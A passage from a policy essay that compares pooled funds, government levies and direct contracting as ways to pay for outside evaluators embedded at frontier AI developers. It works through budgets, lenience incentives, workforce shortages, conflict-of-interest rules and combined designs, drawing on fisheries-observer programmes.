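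The evidence behind the entries varies in strength. The Gujarat evidence comes from a randomised trial, but the trial changed several things at once. The arrangements in AI are only a few months old. The row on protecting individual monitors has the weakest support, because the surveys of fisheries observers could not show whether the funding model affects harassment.

### What each model does best

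Direct contracting is fast. METR's team had nearly the same access as Anthropic's employees by mid-October, about a month after Amodei's essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, nine weeks after Sam Altman had made a similar promise. METR takes no fee, so not all of these arrangements are direct contracts in the full sense. But the developers chose their own evaluators and did not have to wait for a new institution.

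The legal alternatives are much slower. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due in 2028, and the FRONTIER Act's verifiers might not start work until 2029. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier rate, so during a two-year wait it would make about as much progress as it used to make in four years.

A developer that has chosen its evaluator also has a reason to help the evaluation go smoothly. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) notes that AI companies are reluctant to give auditors access to their models. A law can compel them to grant access, but a reluctant company can still make an evaluator's work slow and unpleasant. The Office of Thrift Supervision kept another agency's examiner waiting months for space at Washington Mutual, even though both were government agencies.

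However, a developer that sets the terms can make them narrow. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible assessors for valuable work, but says the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

With a levy, a government can make developers pay even if they would never volunteer, and use the money to employ permanent staff with legal powers. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies did more of the auditing in industries where the information was sensitive, firms' claims were expensive to check and accidents could badly hurt outsiders. All three conditions apply to frontier AI. The researchers estimate, very roughly, that a jurisdiction the size of the United States or the EU might need hundreds of public employees to audit frontier AI. A levy could fund these employees whether or not developers liked their reports.

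A pooled fund can take the choice of evaluator away from developers without new legislation. Companies from several countries could join the same fund, whereas each government can collect a levy only from firms in its jurisdiction. A change of government would also affect a privately run fund less than a public institute.

Small evaluators would also gain some protection from lawsuits. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks for safeguards against retaliatory suits, which could ruin an organisation of METR's size even if it won. A common fund could cover legal costs for all its evaluators, so that each would not have to set money aside for a lawsuit that would probably never happen.

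### A worked budget

Suppose a developer spends $20 billion a year on AI infrastructure and earns $10 billion in revenue. At the rate Koivula and Tlaie suggested for a pooled fund, 0.05% of capital spending, it would contribute $10 million. Alaska's levy is 1.65% of the value of the catch. The nearest equivalent for a developer is revenue, so a levy at that rate would raise $165 million. For direct contracting, the example uses $200 million a year, Anthropic's share of the Accenture plan if all of it were spent on fees. Each embedded evaluator costs $1 million a year, including overheads.

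| Model | Calculation | Money per year | Embedded staff | Who can drop the evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | 0.05% × $20 billion | $10 million | 10 | The fund's administrator |
| Levy | 1.65% × $10 billion | $165 million | 165 | A public body |
| Direct contracting | Fixed commitment | $200 million | 200 | The developer |

The staff numbers assume that each developer's money pays for evaluators at that developer, but a fund or public body could move some evaluators to a company that seemed riskier.

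Of the arrangements compared here, direct contracting funds the most evaluators, but it is also the only one that would let the developer dismiss them all. Larger contracts also strengthen the incentive to be lenient. In the earlier model, an evaluator gains from leniency when p × V exceeds q × S. With the same illustrative penalty as before (a 5% chance of losing $20 million), q × S is $1 million. If V is one year's budget, an evaluator with a $10 million contract gains from leniency only if an honest report raises the chance of losing the client by more than ten percentage points. With a $200 million contract, the threshold is half a percentage point.

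The threshold for the levy is almost as low, at about 0.6 points. But under a levy, a public body decides whether to renew the contract, so the developer's anger need not affect the decision.

Hiring a big firm with a reputation to protect has a real advantage, because a firm as large as Accenture would have much more than $20 million to lose from a scandal. If it stood to lose $1 billion, the threshold for the $200 million contract would rise from half a point to 25 points.

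Accenture's other business with Anthropic may compromise its independence. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude, 150 times the number of evaluators in this example. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a condition Accenture seems unable to meet. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions of dollars in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud.

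The best-funded option can therefore be the least independent, but it doesn't have to be, because the differences in funding come mostly from the rates chosen. A pooled contribution of 1% of infrastructure spending would raise $200 million, and so would a levy of 2% of revenue. A levy of 0.1% of revenue would raise only $10 million.

The formula matters more as the company grows. If infrastructure spending doubled to $40 billion while revenue rose by 20%, the pooled contribution would double to $20 million and the levy would rise to $198 million. The direct contract would stay at $200 million unless the developer agreed to increase it. Capital spending probably tracks the evaluators' workload better than revenue does.

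All three staff numbers are too high because evaluators must also pay for computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* argues that the debate about access to models has neglected how much data and computing power a meaningful audit requires. If computing took half of each budget, the staff numbers would fall to 5, 82 and 100.

Developers could give evaluators free computing power, as they do for METR, but they could also withdraw it. Adan and colleagues, in their framework for judging who controls an evaluator's resources, class a philanthropic grant as under the evaluator's control, but credits from a technology provider as only partly so. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and three international testing exercises, and found that evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the necessary computing, funding and model access had at most partial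 independence. A levy or pooled fund should therefore pay for computing as well as salaries, although only the developer can provide an unreleased model.

If five developers each wanted 200 evaluators, they would need 1,000 in total, but only a few hundred now work full-time at specialist organisations. Money is less scarce than people. METR, which refuses money from developers, reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. That would pay its 27 technical staff for more than two and a half years at $1 million per person a year.

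### Where the fisheries comparison fails

Alaska's observer programme covers nearly 1,000 vessels, while roughly five companies train the most capable AI models. An AI evaluator with five equal clients would lose 20% of its income if one left and could not easily replace that client, whereas a large observer provider would lose less than 3%. This is a strong reason to prefer a compulsory levy to direct contracting or voluntary funds.

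Coverage is much easier with so few developers, though. Alaska's levy pays for observers on about 17% of the small boats' fishing days, but the 165 evaluators in the example could be at the developer every working day of the year. AI monitoring could therefore avoid the low coverage that is a problem in New England and the western Pacific. But evaluators who are always on site can still miss a great deal if the developer controls which systems and meetings they can see.

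The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can assess frontier models rigorously and securely. The fisheries agency trained 99 new observers for Alaska in 2024, but nobody can yet train AI evaluators at that rate.

Under direct contracting, the richest developer could hire most of the available evaluators even if a rival's models were more dangerous. A fund or public body could send evaluators where the risk seemed highest, which is one of the best arguments for sharing the cost.

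Strict conflict-of-interest rules would also shrink an already scarce workforce under every model. According to Bak-Coleman, the employment check in the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between industry and auditing in either direction. That would close part of the gap, but if, for example, 300 people could do this work and 100 of them had left a developer within the past two years, a two-year cooling-off period would exclude a third of the workforce.

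Requiring evaluators to sell their shares would exclude fewer people, but it may take time because, as Koivula and Tlaie note, former employees of AI companies often have to wait before they can sell. In the meantime, a fund with several evaluators could at least keep them away from their former employer, whereas a small evaluator with one contract might have nobody else to send.

An embedded evaluator may learn secrets that a competitor or foreign government would pay a lot for. Fisheries observers rarely do. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In the first, attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models. Later, attackers systematically probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but a larger industry of evaluators would have more systems to attack.

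Secrets are easier to protect when a small team stays with one developer and works on its premises. This suits direct contracting, and public staff could work in the same way. It is harder for a pooled fund that rotates evaluators among rivals. The fund could reduce the risk of leaks by keeping its teams in place and rotating only the senior reviewers, who would read reports without needing access to every system. That would protect secrets better than full rotation, but a team that had grown too close to its developer might leave the most important evidence out of its reports.

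AI evaluators still disagree about what to measure when assessing safety, and the Frontier Model Forum says the lack of common technical standards makes their results difficult to compare. The problem is worst for direct contracting, because the developer can choose an evaluator known for easy tests. It also weakens pooled funds, which could not rely on repeat measurements as much as the Gujarat trial did.

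Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which evaluators would try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. A second team could then test the same claims. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has argued that repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. But a developer could choose claims it was sure to satisfy, so whoever runs the levy or fund should specify the subjects on which developers must make claims.

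Fisheries agencies can use similar sampling methods for years, but AI changes rapidly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse when their assumptions no longer hold, and they want auditors to do new reviews after major releases and serious incidents.

That kind of work needs money at short notice. Direct contracting is the most flexible because the developer and the evaluator can agree on extra work the same day, but the developer can also refuse. A levy adjusts slowly if it is due only once a year, as Alaska's and the EU's are.

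A $10 million reserve would let a public body or fund send 40 extra evaluators to a developer for three months after a serious incident, if it could find that many. The administrator should be able to spend this money without the developers' approval, because they could otherwise block an investigation by delaying their vote.

### Combined designs

Governments can combine these models. They can separate collecting the money from choosing the evaluator and doing the work, as Alaska does for its small boats.

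The same arrangement could work for AI. A government could collect the $165 million in the example and use it to hire private evaluators for fixed terms. The developer would have no say in whether the evaluators' contracts were renewed, and the evaluators could pay more than civil-service salaries. But a government that came to depend on one AI evaluator, as Alaska's levy-funded programme depends on AIS, would struggle to dismiss it. Splitting the work among several evaluators from the start would be safer, even if it cost more.

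Stein and colleagues suggest that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Private firms under public oversight would audit governance and security, and test models from the outside. A public body could appoint these firms to audits from a pool, according to their expertise. The balance between public and private roles differs widely between American aviation and telecommunications. Public bodies are heavily involved at every stage of auditing aircraft, whereas for the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence and public bodies check only the auditors.

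If the government kept $65 million for 65 public evaluators and divided the other $100 million equally among four private ones, each private evaluator would receive $25 million and none would be too large to replace. The main danger is that ministers might prefer quiet evaluators, particularly if the government had promised that a model was safe or wanted to use it for defence. Publishing as much of each report as possible would reduce that danger, as would some philanthropic funding for evaluators outside the scheme.

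Random assignment would require less new administration. Developers would keep paying, as factories in Gujarat do, but a neutral body would choose the evaluator at random. Illinois could make this change to its audit law without collecting more money. Since the evaluator's next job would not depend on the developer's opinion, p would be close to zero, provided developers also had no influence over which evaluators were eligible.

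The small number of evaluators is a serious problem for a draw. Suppose six are qualified, but two do other business with the developer and another works closely with its main rival. A draw among the remaining three is fairly predictable, and the developer could cultivate all of them with offers of jobs or consulting work. A draw that ignored expertise might also send specialists in hacking to judge biological risks. The neutral body could draw separately for each kind of risk, but each draw would then have even fewer names.

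I would rather have a good evaluator appointed for three years by a public body than a poorly matched one chosen by lottery.

 Random assignment will become more useful as the number of evaluators grows.

Developers could also keep choosing and paying their evaluators, as European platforms do with their auditors, while a levy paid for people to check the evaluators' work. In Gujarat, repeating a fifth of the measurements would have added about 12% to the auditors' fees. Adding 12% to the $200 million contract would provide $24 million, enough for 24 checkers, and a levy of 0.24% of the developer's revenue would cover it. The checkers could read the unredacted reports, rerun some of the tests and ask why an evaluator had left something out.

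Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for a similar purpose, modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of American public companies. The government would have final approval of its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. This design keeps the speed of direct contracting and needs relatively little public money, so it is probably the easiest combination to introduce soon. It would work better if developers also lost the power to cancel contracts early. The nonprofit's checkers would need to be about as expert as the evaluators, so it would have to compete with evaluators for the same scarce people.

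Developers can limit their own power over evaluators without waiting for any of these institutions. They could let evaluators speak directly and privately to their boards, as the AI Evaluator Forum asks in its letter, so that managers are not the only people in the company who hear about a problem. They could also sign contracts that prohibit them from cancelling in response to a finding.

A contract signed today could include a clause transferring the power to renew or dismiss the evaluator to a suitable fund or public body once one exists, while the developer keeps paying. Anthropic has said it would prefer pooled or government funding, so it should have little reason to object. The clause would change nothing for the company until such a body existed, and outsiders could reasonably take a refusal as a sign that it wanted to keep choosing its own evaluators.
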